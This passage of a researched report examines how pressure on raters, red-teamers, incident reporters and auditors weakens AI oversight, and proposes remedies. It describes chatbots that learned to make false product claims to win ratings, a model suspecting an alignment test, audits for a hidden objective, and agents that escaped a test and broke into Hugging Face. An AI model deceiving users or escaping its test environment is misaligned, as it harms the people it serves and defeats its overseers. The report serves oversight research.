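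Their paper also explains why random noise does so little harm. Training can improve on the starting model without accurate rewards, as long as the reward model ranks the outputs in the right order. Random flips preserve that order if their probability is below one-half, but one-sided misreporting can destroy it.

These losses are still worth using to correct for careless rating errors. A developer should first check whether the errors run in one direction, for example by comparing exposed and protected ratings, because the correction for random flips can amplify a one-sided error.

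#### Checking against outcomes

Some outputs lead to results that anyone can verify, such as whether a program runs or a product meets the buyer's requirements. Training on these results doesn't rely on a rater's opinion.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. A customer scored −1 if she bought something that failed to meet her requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if she bought a suitable product. In the main experiments, another language model played both the customer and the rater.

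When the rater judged the chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' actual results got worse. In the shopping task, those results eventually became negative. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required feature, before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and results improved together. The chatbots trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

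This corrects ratings from honest people who expected too much, but not from a frightened rater, who can watch the product fail and still give it five stars. When raters are under pressure, the developer should train on the outcome, as recorded by someone who has nothing to lose by reporting a failure. The method also assumes that the outcome arrives soon enough and that the record covers what matters. A sales record can show whether a customer returned a television, but not whether a year of flattering advice harmed her friendships. For rare disasters, there may be no outcomes to learn from until it is too late.

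For some kinds of output, a developer will have neither protected ratings nor outcomes it can check. If it has reason to think that raters are afraid to criticise those outputs, it can leave the comparisons out of training. In the example, the model would then keep producing A and B equally often. This discards what the honest raters knew, but it is better than a model that favours the worse output by 25 to 1.

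## Running red-team tests when testers need the developer's goodwill

A red-team report may come from only three or four people, and if they leave out a single fault, a dangerous model could reach the market. These testers usually need something from the model's developer. Even a developer that never threatens them decides who will test its next model.

### What testers could lose

| What the tester needs or fears | Step it mainly affects | Likely effect |
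|---|---|---|
| An account the developer can close | What she tests | She avoids prompts that could get her banned |
| A paid contract | How hard she tests and what she writes down | She stops when the paid hours run out and words her findings gently so as to be hired again |
| Confidentiality terms | What she publishes | The developer can delay or remove findings |
| A lawsuit | What she tests and publishes | She avoids methods that might count as hacking, or shares results only with friends |
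| Hope of a job at the developer | What she writes down | She describes a serious fault as a minor one |
| Pay and shares, if she is on the staff | How hard she tests and what she writes down | She stops looking once she has enough to approve the launch |

The best-documented of these pressures is the threat of account suspension. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator could plagiarise existing pictures. According to the paper, such risks lead researchers to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images. Many also prefer Meta's Llama models, which they can download and test without an account. Developers that suspend accounts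 more readily may therefore get less scrutiny.

These observations come from informal discussions among researchers who had all chosen to do safety research. The discussions did not include anyone the rules had scared off entirely, so they may understate the problem. But the researchers were also arguing for new protections, and they did not count how many tests people had abandoned.

Testers often cannot tell what will get them banned. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that the terms of all the AI services it examined listed suspension or termination as penalties, but none explained which violation would lead to which penalty. Some rules also forbid the behaviour a researcher wants to study. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict chatbots that pretend to be human, so a psychologist who tests whether people believe such a chatbot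 may break the rules.

In the United States, a developer could also try to sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections. Lawyers have not settled how well either law applies to someone who only types a clever prompt, and few researchers can afford a court case to find out.

Contracts and job prospects are a less obvious source of pressure on testers. OpenAI chooses members of its red-team network for each project at its own discretion, and some take part for only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps them get into the company's access programmes.

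*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or model access had partial independence at most. This finding concerns control of resources and doesn't show whether anyone hid a result, but the paper cites earlier work on the implicit pressure to avoid results that could jeopardise future access.

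Staff have more at stake than outsiders. Suppose an employee owns $500,000 of the developer's shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce their value by 2%. Reporting a fault that delays the launch would cost her $10,000. Owning shares can also encourage honesty, because a scandal after the launch might cost her far more, but unlike the delay, the scandal is not certain. Leaving the company may not free her to speak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

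### What OpenAI's contracts allow testers to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside organisations sign before testing an unreleased model.

- Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. It covers the unreleased model's outputs, the testers' own work based on them and the terms of the contract itself.
- They must submit any publication to OpenAI and get its written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.
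- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets.
- OpenAI offers to pay all of these testers, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result.

The published clause on approval does not list OpenAI's grounds for refusal, so testers have to trust the company's description of its practice. The definition of an unreleased model also includes snapshots, so results from an early version can stay confidential after the finished model is on sale. Several testing organisations have published reports on OpenAI's models after its review, but readers cannot see what the review removed.

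The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' arrangements, relying largely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI let testers publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. In its system cards, OpenAI summarised the testers' findings, let them check the facts and kept the final say over the content. Anthropic and xAI reviewed testers' publications and could redact them, while the Chinese developer Z.ai required no approval once a model was released. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the model outputs and wrote the reports.

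### The safe-harbour proposal

Many testers have no contract and risk a ban or a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer these testers a safe harbour made up of two promises. The first is a legal promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows the developer's rules for disclosing faults. The second is a technical promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise such a tester's account, to hear appeals and to restore accounts closed by mistake. In return, testers would report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

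Developers have adopted parts of the safe-harbour proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security faults, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that opt in promise not to sue testers and to support them if someone else sues them. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or remove the protection retroactively. A badge on a company's HackerOne page shows whether it has joined. But joining does not change which of its systems testers may test. CyberScoop reported at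 the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over their own programmes.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, protects a smaller group more strongly. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and may not retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger. According to a European Commission list quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the signatories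 include Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and xAI signed the safety chapter. But each signatory sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and only those it chooses get this access and protection.

#### Could it shelter misuse?

Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent could claim to be testing whether the model would provide them. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour's protection depends on what a tester does rather than who they are. A tester found on later review to have broken the law or the disclosure rules loses the protection, so malicious use carries the same legal risk as before.

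This is a good defence of the legal promise, because a criminal gains little from knowing that a software company won't sue. It works less well for the technical promise, because closing an account stops misuse immediately, whereas a later review cannot take back instructions the model has already given. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A developer could require this approval for the most dangerous subjects and rely on appeals for everything else.

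A developer that offers a safe harbour cannot promise testers immunity from prosecution, and producing certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose. The developer can also keep its safe-harbour promises and still never invite a critic to test an unreleased model.

### How limited access and time weaken a test

The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute found that the longest access before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro and over five for Grok-4. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious faults, because they lack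 the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Time alone is not enough, since xAI, which makes Grok, still received a failing grade overall in the institute's 2026 index.

Test results also depend on the testers' computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability by the UK's AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A team limited to the lower budget would have reported a much less capable model, and performance was still rising at the higher one.

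Testers may also misread a model if they see only its answers. When the evaluation group Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail a test to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the reassuring result.

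*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, but a team that could only send prompts did not. In their own simulations, Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. Extra queries and computing power helped more with measuring unequal treatment of two groups. A tester who can't get one resource can therefore sometimes bargain for another, though the simulations used small models that Goyal and colleagues had built.

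Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester could leak trade secrets, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. A model may also change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risks with measures such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. But only the developer can grant deeper access, so the testers best equipped to find a hidden fault also most need its goodwill.

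### How much a clean report is worth

A clean report is one that mentions no serious flaw. Suppose 20 out of 100 similar models have a serious flaw, testers find it in 16 of them, and they never report a flaw that isn't there. If they always report what they find, they will write 84 clean reports, 4 of them about flawed models. A model with a clean report therefore has about a 4.8% chance (4 ÷ 84) of having a serious flaw.

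If pressure halves reporting, testers will report only 8 of the 16 flaws. They will then write 92 clean reports, 12 of them about flawed models, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises to 12 ÷ 92 = 13%. In general, it is

*p*(1 − *dr*) ÷ (1 − *pdr*)

where *p* is the chance of a flaw before testing, *d* is the share of flaws that testers find and *r* is the share of those that they report. The table also shows what happens if short access cuts *d* to 50%.

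| Flaws that testers find | They report all | They report half | They report none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 20% |

Only the product of *d* (the share of flaws testers find) and *r* (the share of those they report) affects the result. A clean report from skilled testers who find 80% of flaws and report half of them is as reassuring as one from weak testers who find 40% and report them all. A reader can't tell from the report whether the testers need protection or more time or skill.

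Hiring a second team helps less if both teams depend on the same developer. Suppose each team reports half of what it finds. If the teams decide independently what to report, two clean reports leave an 8.3% chance of a flaw. If they withhold findings about the same models, perhaps because both know which launches matter most to the developer, the chance is 11.5%, not much better than with one team.

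### A procedure for the test

An organisation that commissions a red-team test can reduce these pressures in four steps. Someone outside the team that built the model should carry out these steps.

#### Fix the scope and publication rights beforehand

The developer and the testers should agree in writing on the model version, the subjects, the number of days, the computing budget and the depth of access. They should also agree that the developer may correct facts and remove details that would help an attacker, but only within a deadline, such as the EU Code's 30 business days. The report should mark each place where details were removed.

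Agreeing on a test's scope in advance fails if testers accept a narrow scope to get the work, or have no power to refuse one. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not public. Testers should therefore have the right to list in the report whatever they asked for and did not get. A late change to the model can also make a well-chosen scope obsolete, so the agreement should specify which changes require a new test.

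#### Log every attempt

Software should record every prompt and answer automatically, and someone other than the developer should keep the log. OpenAI recommends that reports state the number of attempts, the budget and the checks for misleading results. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. If only 30 attacks are tried and all fail, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%. Without the log, a report might describe both results as "no successful attacks".

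A log of attempted attacks leaves out those a tester was afraid to try. Testers can also pad the log with easy attacks, much as Amazon's staff ran needless tasks to raise their token counts, so a reviewer should read a sample of the entries instead of only counting them. If the developer can read the log during the test, it might fix only the logged prompts and not the underlying fault.

#### Plant known flaws

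The organiser asks an engineer to secretly alter a copy of the model, for example so that it answers certain questions it should refuse. Testers know that the copy contains planted flaws, but not which ones. Suppose it contains 20, the log shows that testers triggered 16, and their report describes only 8. They found 80% of the flaws and reported half of those, the same rates that gave a 13% chance of a flaw after a clean report.

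Only 20 flaws were planted, so although 40% of them reached the report, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would then be between about 9% and 16%. The organiser can narrow this range by combining results from several tests if the pressure on testers was similar in each.

Planting flaws may also make it safer for testers to report real ones. A tester who reports a real flaw can say she thought it was planted, just as a worker can blame the software for her recorded answer in a survey where the software alters some responses.

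Planted flaws, like known-answer items for raters, reveal fear only if testers can't tell them from real ones. They may also be easier to find than real flaws, which would make the team look more skilled than it is. The engineer who knows where they are might tell colleagues. The organiser must check that no planted flaw remains in the version the developer releases.

#### Pay for effort and not for a favourable result

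Testers should receive a fixed fee for agreed hours, whatever they find. Paying per flaw, as many bug-bounty programmes do, removes the incentive to keep quiet about flaws but encourages testers to report trivial faults or exaggerate them. A tester can collect a fixed fee without trying hard, though the log and the planted flaws should reveal this.

The larger problem is that testers may lose future work if they write a harsh report. Suppose a testing firm earns $200,000 per model and hopes to test five more. If a harsh report raises its chance of losing that work by 10 percentage points, the report costs it an expected 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, or half of its current fee. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result doesn't remove this cost. A contract guaranteeing the firm the next five models would, but only until the firm needs a new contract from the developer.

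## Getting incidents reported when reporting is costly

Red-team tests miss some faults, so developers and regulators also rely on people to report what goes wrong in testing and in use. An employee who notices an incident may have caused it herself, or reporting it may embarrass a manager or delay a launch. If she doesn't report it, the record looks the same as if nothing had happened.

A low incident count can mean that few incidents happened or that people did not report them. Suppose an open team has 20 incidents a year and reports 80% of them, while a frightened team has 40 and reports 30%. The open team reports 16 incidents and the frightened team reports 12, so the team with twice as many incidents looks safer.

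### Hospital units that recorded more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Edmondson had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relations. Investigators had found the errors partly by asking staff, so the counts depended on what staff were willing to say. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

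In the more punitive hospital units described in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers treated mistakes as misbehaviour, and one nurse recalled being treated like a naughty toddler after making one. In the more open units, nurse managers talked about their own mistakes with staff. Wards of the same hospital differed in this way, in groups of about four to 20 people. An AI developer with a good company-wide reporting policy could likewise have one team that hides its incidents.

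Eight units is a small sample, and several later studies found the opposite pattern. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked positive safety attitudes with fewer errors. Another review, *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, includes a study of 28 units in which a non-punitive response to mistakes and a willingness to report were associated with fewer unintended events. These results are compatible with Edmondson's, because a good working atmosphere can both prevent errors and make staff more likely to report them. The recorded count rises or falls depending on which effect is larger, so it can't show how safe a unit is without a separate measure of the errors that occurred.

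### Comparing reports with patients' records

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had such a measure. Its reviewers examined the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. They asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals replied about 266 events. The hospitals had missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%.

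Legal duties to report did not solve the problem. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined how many of the captured events hospitals reported to the federal agency that runs Medicare or to a state regulator.

| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Hospitals gave information about the event | 266 |
| The hospital's own systems had captured it | 94 |
| The hospital also had to report it to an outside authority | 15 |
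| The hospital did so | 5 |

Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, so the true share that hospitals report could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The table also leaves out events that hospitals should have reported but never captured. Hospitals have improved, however, since an HHS OIG study published in 2012 found that they missed 86% of harm events.

The main reason hospitals gave, for 46% of the missed events, was that staff had not considered the event harm, rather than that they were afraid. For another 18%, recording such events was not standard practice. But the hospitals themselves answered the survey, and a hospital is unlikely to know, or admit, that its nurses are afraid of it. Nurses mention fear when researchers interview them. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* summarises a study of 12 clinicians at an Australian hospital who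 named fear of repercussions as a barrier, along with workload, staff shortages and poor understanding of the reporting system. Only two of them had reported an error in the past year.

Others stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. In the interviews for *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, one nurse had reported an error once or twice and never learned what the administration did about it. Protection from retaliation would not lead this nurse to report more.

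### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known system for making reports less risky for the people who make them is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Before it existed, pilots reported hazards to their own airline, and other airlines had no way of finding out. According to the pilots' association AOPA, United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed a fatal 1974 TWA crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

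ASRS began in 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity, but NASA runs it. The FAA gave NASA this role because it recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts.

#### How NASA hides the reporter

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top.
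2. Experienced analysts read it and can contact her with questions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined flying time at over 175,000 hours.
3. NASA deletes names of people and companies and any other identifying details. It returns the strip to the reporter as proof that she filed, then destroys the original report, as the flight-training site Boldmethod explains.
4. NASA publishes findings and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

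#### What immunity covers

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn about a violation from another source, such as radar. It will then waive the penalty if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
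- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she should have noticed it.

She cites the returned strip as evidence for the last condition. The design therefore gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes, as well as removing a reason not to. A separate programme covers air traffic controllers.

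#### How many reports arrive, and what the number means

By September 2017, ASRS had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alert messages, about one for every 234 reports, according to NASA (2017). AOPA says the reports led to the sterile cockpit rule, which forbids pilots to chat or do unrelated tasks during critical parts of a flight.

ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017, compared with 61,018 in 2011. More people may have heard of the system or wanted its immunity, so this 55% increase does not show that flying had become more dangerous. The reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. It adds that many airlines now monitor flight data automatically and encourage crews to explain anything that may have triggered an alert, which could also change what crews send to NASA. A hundred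 reports of confusion at one runway are good evidence that the runway is confusing, but they do not show that it is twice as confusing as a runway with fifty reports.

#### What would be harder with AI

An AI regulator could copy the practice of having one body receive reports and another punish. Immunity from the regulator's penalties would help less, because an employee of an AI developer has more reason to fear her employer than the regulator, and her employer could still dismiss her.

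Removing names would also protect fewer people in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report to ASRS is one of about 8,000 that month, and the industry has many airlines. If a regulator received two reports a year about models that only a handful of companies can train, readers might guess the company, and its managers might guess the employee. ASRS also excludes accidents, so it is a precedent for learning from mistakes and near misses, not for investigating disasters.

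### What the law requires for AI

The European Union and California both require companies to report certain AI incidents, but neither has published a count.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
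| Start date | Probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | January 2026 |
| First official count | None yet | Due on 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law postpones the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 73 applies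 only to high-risk systems, so its reporting duty probably starts on the same dates, but a provider should confirm this in the amended text.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

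The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that escapes control.
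- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first large test of the law exposed a gap in what must be reported. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require serious harm to have occurred already. California could therefore publish a count of zero for a year in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms in dozens of incidents, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework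 is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A low count can mean that few incidents happened, that people did not report them, or that the definition excluded them.

OpenAI revealed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. In November, the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, concluded that California still had to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

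Also in November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on a lack of safeguards (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). Other developers might conclude that keeping quiet is safer, although Hugging Face could have revealed this attack even if OpenAI had not. SB 53 does not offer companies that report promptly a waiver like the FAA's. A waiver would be harder to justify for a company than for a pilot, because the people harmed may be outsiders who deserve compensation. A regulator could instead reduce fines for companies that report promptly and leave victims' claims untouched.

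### Protection for employees who report

A company can report only what its staff tell it or what its software records. SB 53 therefore also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporter monthly, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses.

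The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee is dismissed, for example, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court to block the dismissal while the case continues, and recover legal fees if she wins.

These rules have three weaknesses for someone deciding whether to speak:

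- **Who counts.** The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who overhears something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the act gives no protection to outside red-teamers.
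- **Whom she tells.** She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not protect her if she tells a journalist.
- **What retaliation costs the developer.** LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the penalty at $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million earns that in about 10 minutes. LawAI also notes that the agencies that receive the reports have little clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

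#### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until 2024, OpenAI put much heavier pressure on people who left. According to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had seen the exit agreement, it barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For someone with $2 million in vested shares, a 1% chance of losing them over one critical remark is an expected cost of $20,000.

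After Vox published Piper's findings in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). The news site Quartz reported that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

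*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published after the change, estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had said publicly that they were free to speak. Many more were probably free by then but hadn't announced it. Some people on the post's list worked on safety evaluations or AI policy. Because the terms were secret, people could easily have mistaken these experts' silence for approval of OpenAI.

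The Information reports that OpenAI adopted a whistleblower policy after Anthropic did, and that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop the employees it covers from going to the authorities, but it does not ban clauses against criticising the company in public.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

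An organisation can estimate how many incidents nobody reported by comparing the reports from two separate channels. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year. Reviewers who have not seen those reports search the system's logs and find 50, of which 10 are also among the staff reports. Staff therefore reported 10 out of 50, or 20%, of the incidents in the logs. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 20% of the total, which must be

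40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The two channels together found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different incidents, so about 120 are missing from both. With only 10 matches, the estimate is rough. Staff could plausibly have reported anywhere from 11% to 33% of incidents, which would put the total between about 120 and 360.

#### When fear hides an incident from both channels

The calculation assumes that an incident in the logs is as likely as any other to appear in a staff report. Fear can make this assumption false. An engineer who is afraid to report that she gave an agent forbidden access might also delete the log, or run the agent on a machine that keeps no logs. Suppose there are 100 such incidents in addition to the 200 already estimated.

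| | Incidents that can come to light | Incidents hidden by fear | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Staff reports | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found in logs | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Found in both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Estimate | | | 200 |

The hidden incidents don't change any of the counts, so the estimate stays at 200 when the true number is 300. The estimate is also too low if frightening incidents are merely less likely than others to appear in each channel. The hospital reviews have the same weakness, because the staff who write incident reports also write much of the patient's record.

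Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If reviewers miss that five of the log entries describe incidents staff had already reported, the number of matches falls to five and the estimate doubles to 400. The estimate will also be too high if reviewers skip parts of the logs because someone has already reported a problem there.

Reports from outside victims and security researchers can serve as a third channel for checking the estimate. This channel does not depend on the staff, because outsiders learned of the harm from its effects. If the total is 200, the 80 known incidents are 40% of it, so about 12 of every 30 incidents that outsiders report should already be on the list. If only five are, the total is probably closer to 80 × 30 ÷ 5 = 480. This check works poorly for incidents inside a developer's own systems, because outsiders rarely notice them.

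### Mandatory, confidential and anonymous reporting

Mandatory reporting requires companies to report incidents and penalizes them if they don't. It suits incidents that would cost a company sales or lead to a lawsuit, since few companies will volunteer those every time. It can also protect an employee, who can tell her manager that the law required the report. But it works only if the authority can discover what the company left out, and the hospitals that reported five of 15 events show that a legal duty alone may achieve little.

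In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who the reporter is but keeps her identity from everyone else. The recipient can ask her questions, check that she was in a position to know what she reported, and give her a receipt that entitles her to immunity. This works only if she trusts the recipient, which is why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs ASRS.

Anonymous reporting requires less trust because nobody knows who the reporter is. But anonymous reports are harder to investigate, since a vague message such as "the agent had access it shouldn't have" may be useless if nobody can ask which agent. A two-way mailbox, which lets the reporter read and answer questions without giving her name, solves much of this problem. Withholding her name does not help when the contents of the report identify her. If only three people saw an incident, a manager who reads the report has three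 suspects, and legal protection from dismissal matters more than anonymity.

| Main pressure | Most suitable channel | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company fears lawsuits or lost sales | Mandatory reporting, with outside checks of the logs | The company decides that the incident falls below the threshold |
| The reporter fears punishment for her own mistake | Confidential reporting with a waiver of penalties | She fears colleagues or a manager more than the regulator |
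| The reporter fears her manager | Confidential reporting to an outside body | The manager guesses who knew |
| The reporter trusts nobody with her name | Anonymous reporting through a two-way mailbox | The details of the incident identify her |
| The reporter depends on the system and fears losing it | Automatic logging, reviewed by someone who does not use the system | The incident leaves no trace in the logs |

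Hiding reporters' names does not help people who fear losing the system itself, such as nurses who rely on it to get through a night shift. Their hospital can make reporting less of a hardship by promising extra staff while it investigates.

Most organisations will need more than one reporting channel, and the people who run each one should tell reporters what happened next, so that they don't give up because they never heard back. Managers should also avoid rewarding teams for low incident counts, because a team that would lose its bonus for reporting a tenth incident has good reason not to report it.

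## Keeping oversight bodies independent of the developers and systems they judge

An incident report changes little unless someone with authority acts on it, which is the job of oversight bodies such as regulators, audit firms and groups of outside evaluators. A developer may choose and pay its own auditor, decide which files the auditor sees, and edit the published report. The best evidence of how this control affects auditors' verdicts, and of how to correct them, comes from factories in western India.

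### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants in the state to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to measure its air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform to this system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the reform and left the rest under the old system.

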